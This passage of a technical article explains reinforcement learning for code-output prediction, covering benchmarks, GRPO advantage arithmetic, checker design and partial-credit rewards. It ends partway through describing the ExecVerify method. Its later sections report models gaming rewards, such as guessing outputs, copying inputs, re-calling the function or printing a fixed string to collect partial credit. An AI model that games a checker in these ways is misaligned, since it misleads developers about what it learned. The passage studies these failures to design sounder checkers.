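# Training code models to predict program output with reinforcement learning: what different rewards teach, and whether it improves programming

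## Output prediction and how a checkable reward trains it

In output prediction, a language model reads a program and an input, then states the exact result the program would return, without running it. Researchers also call this task code execution or code reasoning. Since 2025 several groups have trained models on it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The task suits this training because an interpreter, the software that runs a program, can easily supply the correct answer, so nobody has to grade the attempts by hand. Whether the training also makes a model better at writing and repairing code is a separate question that is harder to answer.

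### One program, three tasks

The example throughout is a six-line Python function that adds up the digits in a string and returns whether the sum is even.

```python
1  def f(s):
2      total = 0
3      for c in s:
4          if c.isdigit():
5              total += int(c)
6      return total % 2 == 0
```

Given `f` and the input `"a7b3"`, a model doing output prediction should answer `True`, since 7 and 3 make 10. The execution trace, which is the record of which statements ran and what values the variables held after each one, shows how the program gets there. In condensed form, with one row for each pass through the loop:

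| Lines that run | `c` | `total` |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none yet | 0 |
| 3, 4 | `"a"` | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | `"7"` | 7 |
| 3, 4 | `"b"` | 7 |
| 3, 4, 5 | `"3"` | 10 |
| 3, 6 (returns `True`) | `"3"` | 10 |

In input prediction, the reverse task, the model receives `f` and the output `True` and has to find an input that produces it. Several inputs work, including `"a7b3"`, `"2"` and the empty string, whose digits sum to zero. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers both tasks, therefore accepts any input on which the function returns the stated output. *CodeCrash* (2025) likewise uses an input-prediction prompt which says that several answers may exist and only one is needed.

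In code generation, the model writes a program from a description in words, such as "return whether the digits of a string add up to an even number". Graders run the program on unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs, and usually report pass@1, the share of problems that a single attempt solves. On HumanEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind, scores have risen from single digits to above 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

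The three tasks are closely related. *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025) treats program, input and output as a triple with one member missing. Finding the output is deduction, finding the input is abduction, and finding the program is induction. Code generation does not quite match induction as defined here, because the inductive task starts from example inputs and outputs, without a verbal description.

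### Why predict what an interpreter can compute

An interpreter computes a program's output exactly, so training a model to predict it needs some justification. One reason is that much code is hard to run. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* that most programs on GitHub cannot be executed at scale, because they depend on files, program inputs, external modules and third-party packages that are unavailable.

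A second answer is that a model may need to check its own code while it is still reasoning, when it may have no interpreter to call. In *SemCoder*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to explain a program's behaviour in words, much as programmers do in "rubber-duck debugging" when they explain code aloud to an inanimate object. They report that this verbal reasoning was about as effective for fixing bugs as giving the model real execution traces. It also has a practical advantage, because an explanation can skip the hundreds of numbers in an array and describe only the property that matters for the bug.

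The third reason is more a hope that a model able to follow execution will program better. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) name code generation and mathematical reasoning among the tasks that stand to benefit.

Small models had room to improve. In *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) manually examined 50 wrong output predictions from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Only three of the errors came from misunderstanding the code, while the other 47 came from mistakes in stepping through its execution. In one case, the model correctly described a loop that runs only while a string contains the letter "a", but then entered the loop with the string "biec".

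### The benchmarks

CRUXEval consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the matching output. To build it, Gu and colleagues gave the model Code Llama 34B the names of 69 built-in methods for strings, dictionaries and lists, and had it write 102,000 functions that used them. They then removed functions that used floating-point arithmetic, imports or randomness, had side effects, or ran for more than two seconds. They judged that a good programmer could do each remaining problem mentally in a minute or so.

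GPT-4, the strongest model tested, still predicted the wrong output for some of these functions. One function strips all trailing "a"s from a string and then all trailing "e"s. On `"xxxxaaee"`, the first step removes nothing because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects contest problems with their release dates, so that testers can restrict an evaluation to problems newer than a model's training data. Its execution task has 479 samples, built from correct, human-written solutions that users had submitted to 85 LeetCode problems. A separate task in the benchmark, test output prediction, gives the model the problem statement and an input but no program. In the running example, the model would see the sentence about even digit sums and an input, but not the six lines of code.

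REval goes inside the run. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, adapted existing code benchmarks to four kinds of question, each of which has a counterpart in `f("a7b3")`:

- Coverage: does line 5 run on this input? It does, though on `"abc"` it would not.
- State: what are the type and value of `total` after line 5 runs for the first time? An integer, 7.
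- Path: when line 4 has just run with `c` equal to `"b"`, which line comes next? Line 3.
- Output: what does the function return? `True`.

Chen and colleagues also scored consistency across the four questions, because a correct answer to a later question should depend on correct answers to the earlier ones. A model that identifies the next line correctly but gets the variable's value wrong has probably not followed the program. The models they tested averaged 44.4% accuracy but only 10.3 on consistency.

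Scores have since climbed. In early 2024, GPT-4 predicted 63% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned step by step first. In July 2025, Tang and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 90.5% on CRUXEval outputs and 84.8% on LiveCodeBench outputs. On REval it reached 87.5% for coverage, 84.5% for output, 72.4% for state and 64.7% for path, so it predicted a program's final output more accurately than its intermediate states or execution path. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, so these figures are not a good measure of the best current models.

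High CRUXEval scores may overstate the skill. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) replaces the toy functions with real-world code, where an input may be an object with many attributes. It reports that the strong CRUXEval performance does not carry over, even though the prompts gave the object's structure and models only had to fill in its values.

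Two of these benchmark papers compare how well models predict output with how well they write code. Across the models that Jain and colleagues tested, scores on code generation and code execution correlated at 0.89, which is high but below the 0.98 between generation and repair. Gu and colleagues found a similar trend among base models, but some fine-tuned models didn't fit it. WizardCoder 34B and Phind 34B, which their developers had fine-tuned on material derived from GPT models, beat Code Llama 34B by more than 20 points on HumanEval but showed no comparable lead on CRUXEval. So it is possible to improve code generation a lot while leaving execution roughly unchanged. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better at everything, so only a training experiment, not a correlation, can show whether training on execution improves generation.

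### The training loop

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer and sets the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts RLVR with methods that learn a reward from human preferences, which suit qualities such as clarity that have no definitive right answer. Lambert, who took part in the work that coined the term, recalls that the group first chose "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They changed the name because some tasks have many correct solutions and need only a function that can recognise one. Input prediction is such a task because different inputs can produce the same output, whereas output prediction has a single correct answer to check against.

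For output prediction the loop runs as follows, with the settings that Tang and colleagues used.

1. The model receives `f` and `"a7b3"` and writes several complete responses, called rollouts. Tang and colleagues sampled five for each prompt.
2. A script extracts the final answer from each rollout. The prompt requires the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, so a simple text search is enough.
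3. The script compares each answer with the value that the interpreter returned. A match earns a reward of 2 and anything else earns 0, including a response that overruns the limit of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes).
4. The training software converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how far each rollout did better or worse than the others in its group.
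5. The optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of the better rollouts become more probable and those of the worse ones less so. The loop then moves to the next batch of prompts, and returns to the same programs in later passes.

The comparison in step 3 can simply evaluate `f("a7b3") == answer` in Python. The checker must then reject an answer that just calls `f` again, since that would always match.

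Step 4 is where the algorithm comes in. Most of the work on output prediction uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lambert traces to the DeepSeekMath project. Its advantage formula is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts for one prompt, $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards across those $G$ rollouts. Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage, $\hat{A}_i$.

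Suppose that three of five rollouts correctly answer `True` and two answer `False`. The rewards are 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.98. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. A reward of 1 for a correct answer would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. The advantages depend only on the mix of right and wrong answers within the group. If all five rollouts give the same answer, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

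The advantages then enter the objective that training maximises. Token number $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the quantity

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and the objective is an average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the $G$ rollouts in the group, and finally over the prompts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ divides the probability that the updated model gives to token $t$ by the probability it had when the model wrote the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band of width $\varepsilon$ on either side of 1, so that one lucky rollout cannot drag the model too far. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises drift away from a fixed reference model. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning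 models now leave that penalty out.

GRPO appeals to small laboratories because it doesn't require them to train a second network or hold it in memory. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses that network to estimate how much reward each token will lead to. GRPO instead compares each answer's reward with the group average.

### From copying explanations to rewarding answers

The older way to train output prediction is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each next token in text that a teacher has written. Suppose the teacher explains `f("a7b3")` character by character. A student that picks out 7 and 3 first and then adds them arrives at the same `True`, but gets no credit for it because the loss has no term for a correct answer. The student also gets full credit for copying a teacher's mistake. In reinforcement learning with a final-answer reward, the model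 instead writes its own text, and the reward depends only on the answer.

Supervised training for output prediction has the longer history. Liu and colleagues trace "learning to execute" back to a recurrent neural network that Zaremba and Sutskever built in 2014. They note that as late as 2021, Austin and colleagues found that even their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, generally could not predict a program's output. Liu and colleagues' own system, CodeExecutor, learned to write out the entire trace, much like the table for `f` above. To get enough runnable code, they took programming contest submissions and mutated them, for instance by reversing a loop or replacing `break` with `continue`. Training progressed from easy to hard, starting with about nine million single-line programs and ending with 2.8 million mutated submissions.

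Ding and colleagues trained SemCoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on prose instead of the rigid trace format. Its training data included "forward monologues", which describe a program's execution, and "backward monologues", which reason from an output to the conditions an input must meet. For `f` and `True`, a backward monologue would derive the condition that the digit sum is even, then give a string that meets it. SemCoder scored 63.9% on CRUXEval output prediction, compared with 59.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

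CodeI/O (Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach at a much larger scale. Tang and colleagues count about 3.5 million explanations from a teacher model, though many of the programs were simple to execute.

*Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (Jung, Zhou and Chen, 2025) tests how much the form of the teacher's text matters by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on different kinds of text derived from the same source programs. Raw debugger traces cut the model's average over a set of coding, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks from 56.7% to 36.4%. Traces that another model had rewritten as ordinary prose raised the average to 58.5%. Explanations in the style of CodeI/O, which a teacher writes without seeing a trace, left it almost unchanged at 56.9%. Jung and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 check 200 sampled explanations for errors. It judged the intermediate steps correct in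 73.0% of the CodeI/O-style texts and 91.5% of the trace-based ones. The exact rates deserve some caution because the judge was itself a language model, but the gap is wide. A student that imitates the CodeI/O-style texts is learning a fair number of wrong steps.

Researchers moved to reinforcement learning in 2025. Tang and colleagues describe CodeReasoner as, to their knowledge, the first work to apply it directly to code reasoning. They kept the supervised stage as a warm-up, in which the model learns from worked explanations by a stronger model, QwQ-32B, before reinforcement learning begins. Their ablation on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code, shows what each stage contributes. The figures are pass@1 in percent.

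| Training | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | LiveCodeBench outputs | LiveCodeBench inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 46.8 |
| Warm-up only | 75.1 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 31.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.5 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 48.2 |
| Both | 85.6 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 74.3 |

Neither stage alone does much for all four tasks. The warm-up improves output prediction on CRUXEval but makes input prediction much worse. (The paper's text places the decline in the output tasks, but its table and case study both indicate the input tasks.) Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking. They suggest that the student learns from the teacher to question its own reasoning, but not when to stop. In their example, the warmed-up model kept reconsidering whether an input should be a string or a list until it ran out of space. Giving overlong responses zero reward discourages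 this. Reinforcement learning without the warm-up is steadier but gains only a few points. Tang and colleagues favour the explanation that it can strengthen only ways of reasoning the model already produces occasionally.

The size of the combined gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Qin and colleagues retrained CodeReasoner as a baseline, using the same base model but their own training configuration. It scored 73.5% on CRUXEval output prediction, compared with 85.6% in the original paper. Their untrained model also started higher, at 68.7% with one worked example in the prompt, so the gain was about 5 points rather than about 25. The retrained version was not worse on every benchmark, since it scored 84.6% on LiveCodeBench, slightly above the original. Averaged over output prediction on all three benchmarks in Qin and colleagues' setup, CodeReasoner and another method that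 uses reinforcement learning scored 79.2% and 77.4%, four to six points above CodeI/O and SemCoder, which use no reward and reached about 73%.

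## What follows from rewarding only the final answer

A final-answer reward marks each rollout in a group as right or wrong, and GRPO uses the proportion of right answers to compute an update. Much of what this training can teach can therefore be worked out from that proportion with arithmetic.

### The size of the update

Let $p$ be the share of correct rollouts in a group, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantage formula becomes

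$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For groups of eight, the size that Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used in *ExecVerify*, the values are:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
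| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The rarer a success is within its group, the more strongly training reinforces it, and rare failures are likewise discouraged more strongly than routine ones. The update for the whole group is largest at middling success rates. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the update's average size as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the difference between what makes correct rollouts more probable and what makes wrong ones more probable, where $p$ is now the model's underlying success rate on the program. The square-root factor is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.33 when it succeeds in one attempt out of eight, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

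Groups with no update are common. A model that solves a program 10% of the time will get all eight attempts wrong in 43% of groups, and one that solves it 95% of the time will get all eight right in 66%, so many developers filter the programs they train on by difficulty.

Mroueh (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and a penalty for drifting from the reference model converges to a higher success rate than that model's. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that the analysis holds for any right-or-wrong reward. GRPO therefore trains the model to produce more of whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers it accepts by mistake.

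Developers differ on whether a wrong answer should receive a reward of 0 or −1. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives both as typical values, and *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) uses +1 for correct output predictions and −1 for wrong ones. The choice makes no difference under standard GRPO, because −1/+1 rewards are 0/1 rewards doubled and shifted down by 1, and the advantage formula cancels both changes.

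The choice between 0/1 and −1/+1 rewards does matter in variants such as Dr. GRPO, which don't divide by the standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, 0/1 rewards give advantages of 0.875 and −0.125, while −1/+1 rewards give 1.75 and −0.25. This doubling acts like a larger step size and halves the relative weight of any drift penalty.

A third reward value also breaks the equivalence. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on programs that the model writes itself, and gives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a malformed one. If GRPO used these values on a group with seven wrong answers and one malformed answer, each wrong answer would get an advantage of +0.38, so training would reinforce it merely for its format. Absolute Zero largely avoids this by comparing each attempt with all the batch's attempts at the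 same type of task, rather than at the same program. As a result, however, a correct answer to an easy program counts as much as a correct answer to a hard one.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose a rollout on `f("a7b3")` extracts the digits 7 and 3, adds them to get 8, and answers `True` because 8 is even. The answer is right, so the rollout gets the full reward. If three other rollouts in the group of eight add correctly and the remaining four answer `False`, all four `True` rollouts get an advantage of +1. The optimiser then makes every token of the flawed rollout more probable, including those in `7 + 3 = 8`. If a rollout gets 9 instead, it answers `False` and its tokens become less probable, although its arithmetic is no worse.

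If the last line of the function were `return total` instead, the rollout that got 8 would earn nothing, and a flawed rollout could succeed only if its errors cancelled exactly. In both versions, the check reliably verifies the answer but doesn't test the reasoning. Bad reasoning produces the right output more often when there are fewer plausible outputs.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let $c$ be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. For large groups, the average advantages are

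$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ and $\mu = c\alpha + (1-c)\beta$ is the overall success rate. Whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, sound reasoning gains on average and unsound reasoning loses. So lucky guesses don't stop the training from favouring good reasoning, but they do weaken the signal.

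In the running example, suppose that half the rollouts are sound and that sound reasoning always succeeds. If the function returns the sum, unsound reasoning almost never succeeds, and the average advantages are about +1 for sound rollouts and −1 for unsound ones. If the function returns whether the sum is even, a wrong sum still gives the right answer about half the time, and the averages shrink to +0.58 and −0.58. If unsound reasoning succeeded 90% of the time, perhaps because most outputs in the training set were `True` and the model had learned to answer `True`, the averages would be only +0.23 and −0.23.

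On hard programs, a larger share of the rewarded rollouts are lucky guesses, because fewer rollouts reason soundly. Suppose that only 2% reason soundly and the rest guess. If the output is yes or no and a guess is right half the time, 4% of the rewarded rollouts are sound and 96% are lucky. If a guess is right only once in a hundred attempts, the sound share rises to 67%.

Rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to guess a program's output instead of tracing it, even if $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, as seems likely for program execution because a correct trace ends in the correct output. That condition compares completed reasoning by whether it is sound, but training also changes how often the model uses each method. Suppose careful tracing gives the right answer 70% of the time, because the model sometimes slips, while answering `True` immediately is right 80% of the time. If we sort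 the rollouts by method instead of by soundness, the same formula favours guessing. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but a training set with varied outputs would protect against it.

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer as a mixture of systematic preference and random choice. Adding wrong options to a question makes accidental success less likely, but only slightly if those options are easy to eliminate. By the same reasoning, the number of outputs a program could return is a poor guide to how hard the correct one is to guess. A function that strips trailing spaces could return countless different strings, but when its input has no trailing spaces, a model can predict the output by copying the input.

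Evidence from outside programming is mixed on whether rewarding answers improves reasoning. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model with its untrained base on mathematics problems, and had another language model judge the reasoning. The trained model more often produced a correct answer with correct reasoning, whether they allowed one attempt or as many as 1,024. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained models on questions about images. Answer accuracy rose, but accuracy did not change on a stricter measure that also requires the reasoning to support the answer.

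### Designing the checker

A checker can also reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Comparing text is the simplest method and the one most likely to reject correct answers. For example, Python may print a set as `{1, 2}` where the model writes `{2, 1}`, though these are the same set. Absolute Zero therefore compares values in Python, which handles set order and equivalent fractions. But Python's ordinary equality treats `1` as equal to `True` and `10.0` as equal to `10`, so a checker that should distinguish them must also compare types. The value `nan` ("not a number") also doesn't equal itself, so no prediction of it can pass.

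*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a benchmark of 400 cases, compares JSON by structure and most other text as a sequence of tokens, but requires every byte to match for programs built on one library. It also gives credit for a correct answer in a response that breaks the required format. There is more reason to be strict about format in training, because the model can learn it and a script that searches free text for an answer may pick up the wrong one.

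Checking decimal outputs requires a tolerance. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives `0.30000000000000004`, and a model that answers `0.3` should not be marked wrong. Maimon and colleagues allow a difference of 0.00001. If such a tolerance is absolute, rather than relative to the size of the number, it also accepts 0 for any output with a magnitude below 0.00001.

Some programs have no fixed answer to check against. Absolute Zero runs each program twice and discards it if the outputs differ. This catches most random programs, but one that returns a coin flip will pass half the time. A program that returns today's date will also pass, and its stored answer will be wrong tomorrow. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), which draws its questions from whole software repositories, filters out such values directly, including memory addresses, timestamps and randomly generated identifiers.

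For input prediction, the checker has to run the program on the proposed input, because comparing that input with a stored one would reject most valid answers. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that, after training on 150 billion tokens, a 1.8-billion-parameter model matched the stored input exactly on 17.7% of CRUXEval problems but gave an input that produced the right output on 53.6%. Both ExecVerify and Absolute Zero reward any input that produces the right output.

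That rule is correct, but it makes guessing easier. For `f` and the output `True`, any string without digits works, so a model could answer with the empty string every time without following the loop. The checker also has to execute text that the model wrote, so it is safer to accept only plain values and set a time limit.

The effect of checker errors depends on their kind. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning. If a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. This factor is exact when the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which would leave about 90% of the signal.

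Errors that a model can trigger at will are far more damaging. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that the survey describes, the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In output prediction, the corresponding flaw is a checker that lets the model answer by calling `f` again. Once a few rollouts did this, GRPO would make it more common until every rollout did it.

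### Partial credit for similar text

Exact matching gives no update when every rollout is wrong, so one alternative is to give partial reward to answers that come close. One measure of closeness is edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

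A predicted output that looks similar to the correct one is weak evidence that the model traced the program's execution accurately. If the correct sum is 10, an answer of 9 scores 0 for text similarity because it shares no characters with 10, while 70 scores 0.5 and 100 scores 0.67. For yes-or-no outputs, text similarity adds nothing to a right-or-wrong reward, since every wrong answer gets the same score.

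Longer outputs create a more serious problem because many programs return something that looks like their input. In the CRUXEval problem where `"xxxxaaee"` should become `"xxxxaa"`, GPT-4's wrong answer, `"xxxx"`, scores 0.67. Copying the input unchanged, which requires no execution, scores 0.75.

GRPO then magnifies the difference in reward by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four rollouts copy the input and four answer `"xxxx"`, the copies get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, even though their rewards differ by only 0.08. The advantages would be the same if the copies had been correct. With exact matching, the model would have learned nothing from this group, which is better than learning to copy. A correct rollout does get the highest advantage when one appears, but partial credit matters most in groups without one.

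Few experiments have tested this, and there seems to be no published comparison of similarity and exact-match rewards on output prediction itself. The closest experiment, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), trained models to produce one fixed film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B initially produced it about 0.5% of the time. Training with an exact-match reward raised this to 10%, and training with an edit-distance reward raised it to nearly 50%. The result reversed for a copy of the model that had already been trained on the quotation and began at 14%. Exact match raised that copy to 98.7%, while edit distance did worse, probably because near misses still received high rewards. A similarity reward can therefore help a model find a rare answer but later keep it from producing that answer reliably. However, reciting a fixed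 string involves no computation, and nothing in the task corresponds to copying the input.

In an informal report on the Hugging Face forum, *RLVR for code execution prediction*, a user describes training Qwen3-4B with GRPO and a mixture of dense rewards, which take many values between 0 and 1. The average reward climbed to about 0.98 while exact accuracy stalled at around 72%, and switching to an exact-match reward then did not help. This would be expected if near misses had come to receive almost as much reward as correct answers. However, the user ran no comparison without the dense rewards, and one reply suggests that 72% may be near the limit for a model of that size. Another reply proposes a gated reward, which gives nothing unless the answer is a single valid Python value, then rewards the correct value, and only after that considers the exact text. That would remove the incentive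 to copy, but it would also lose most of the help that dense rewards give with hard programs.

Code generation offers firmer evidence that a more detailed reward can backfire. *Agnostics* (2025) tried a partial reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without error but gave wrong output. The models learned to collect it, often by ignoring the problem and printing a fixed string such as "0". In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for the share of unit tests that its programs passed. Fewer groups went without an update, but the model ended up worse than one trained with an all-or-nothing reward. They attribute this to the large number of easy tests. On more than half of the problems in one dataset, the model already passed over 90% of the tests most of the time, so programs earned more reward by passing the easy tests reliably than by passing a hard one. A similarity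 score on a long output has the same weakness, because most of the score can come from characters that are easy to predict. Wang and colleagues did beat the all-or-nothing reward after giving more weight to hard tests and adding a reward for passing the whole suite, so partial credit can work if the weights are chosen carefully.

### Whether this is reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to correct outputs that a model reaches through inconsistent reasoning, and *ContextRL* (2026) does the same for questions about images. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model, calls this "false positive verification".

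The objection to calling this "hacking" is that the model predicted the output, as the task required, and the checker made no mistake. Gupta and Joshi trace the disagreement to which reward the designer intended. A lucky `True` is a success if the designer wants correct answers, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. People who train output prediction mostly want valid reasoning, since they hope the model will learn to follow programs. The complaint from Wang, Li and colleagues is therefore reasonable, but it is about a reward that measures too little, while "hacking" suggests that the model has found a way around the reward.

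Whether to call a behaviour a hack depends partly on whether it becomes more common because it is rewarded. The term is a stretch for a model that slips and adds 7 and 3 to get 8, but it fits better if the model has learned to answer `True` whenever a function ends in a comparison. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes a similar distinction in code generation. Its audit covered 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed a stricter set of tests, and 48% of them were truly wrong. It says that these programs "exploit" the tests only in the sense that they collect reward, because the model had not learned to produce them.

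The name matters because it suggests how to fix the problem. When a model is rewarded for answering `f("a7b3")`, the developer can change the checker to reject that answer. A better checker won't help when the model guesses `True` and is right, because the answer is correct. The developer then has to choose programs whose outputs are harder to guess, or reward something besides the output.

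## Training runs that compare final-answer rewards with questions about intermediate states

Developers can reward a model for correctly answering questions about what happens while a program runs, as well as for predicting its output. Two papers from the same group allow a comparison. CodeReasoner (Tang et al., 2025) rewarded only the final answer, while ExecVerify (Tang et al., 2026) added questions about variable values and which line runs next. Both papers use Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as their main model and test it on the same benchmarks. ExecVerify also includes a training run that rewards only the final answer.

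### Training CodeReasoner on the final answer

The programs in earlier training sets often looked complex but did very little. Tang and colleagues give the example of a class full of getters and setters whose only real effect is to update a dictionary. For CodeReasoner, they had QwQ-32B write a short function around each method of Python's built-in types. They randomly chose whether the function had to nest calls, use other methods or contain a structure such as an `if` inside a `while` loop. They made more cases by substituting random strings and changing integers by up to five, then discarded any case that crashed or returned more than 50 characters. After removing code that overlapped with the benchmarks, they had 17,332 cases for the supervised warm-up and 18,796 for reinforcement learning.

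For the warm-up, Tang and colleagues used QwQ-32B to generate explanations of how to get from a program's input to its output, and from an output back to a possible input. They kept an explanation only if running the program confirmed its final answer. An explanation with a wrong step could still pass if its final answer was right, so this filter has the same weakness as a final-answer reward. They believe such cases are very rare because QwQ-32B is a strong model.

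The reinforcement learning stage then went through its cases twice, with a reward of 2 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8, so the share of correct responses rose from 30% to 90%. The share of responses that ran into the length limit, which receive no reward, fell from about 35% to 5%. Among the responses the model finished, the share that were correct rose from about 46% to about 95%, so it learned to answer more accurately as well as to finish more often, at least on the training programs.

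The two stages together did far better than either alone on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. The results differ somewhat on REval, which also includes questions about the program's execution. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Training | Coverage | State | Path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Warm-up only | 85.1 | 63.7 | 47.3 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 77.2 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 53.7 |
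| Both | 86.4 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 84.3 |

Here the warm-up produced most of the gain. Reinforcement learning after the warm-up added only 1.3 to 4.1 points to each score here, but it added more than 40 points to input prediction on both CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, where the warmed-up model had been overthinking. Without the warm-up, reinforcement learning lowered the output prediction score on REval from 60.3% to 53.7%, although output prediction was one of the two tasks it rewarded.

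The gains also depend on the reasoning the model writes before answering. When Tang and colleagues required an immediate answer, accuracy on CRUXEval outputs was 53.8%, below the untrained model's 61.0%. The quality of the intermediate steps therefore matters, but the reward does not measure it.

With both stages, accuracy rose by 15.5 points on State, which asks for a variable's value and type, but by only 1.7 points on Path, which asks for the next line. In a 14-billion-parameter version of the model, State accuracy rose from 60.0% to 79.9%, while Path accuracy slipped from 61.0% to 60.6%. Llama3-8B's State accuracy instead fell from 38.8% to 12.9%, even though its output prediction on CRUXEval improved from 39.3% to 71.0%.

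Tang and colleagues do not explain that fall, which may have more to do with the form of the answers than with the ability to follow a program. They suspect a similar problem in SemCoder, which gave no meaningful answers to State and Path questions and probably misinterpreted the prompts. In any case, a model can become much better at predicting outputs without becoming better at answering questions about execution steps.

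### Turning a run into questions

ExecVerify puts questions of this kind into the training itself. The procedure that Tang and colleagues describe works as follows.

1. The interpreter runs the program and records every line it executes, along with the values and types of the variables.
2. A script compares the variables before and after each line. Whenever one has changed, the script writes a question asking for its new value and type. Tang and colleagues call these data-flow questions.
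3. The script also writes control-flow questions, which ask what line runs next. It does so after every `if`, `while` or `for`, and whenever the program jumps back to an earlier line.
4. The script shuffles all the questions from the run and picks up to ten. The average program supplies 7.8, of which 4.6 are about data flow and 3.2 about control flow.
5. The model receives the program with numbered lines, a request for the output and the selected questions. It writes a single passage of reasoning, followed by all its answers in order.
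6. A checker compares each answer with the recorded trace.

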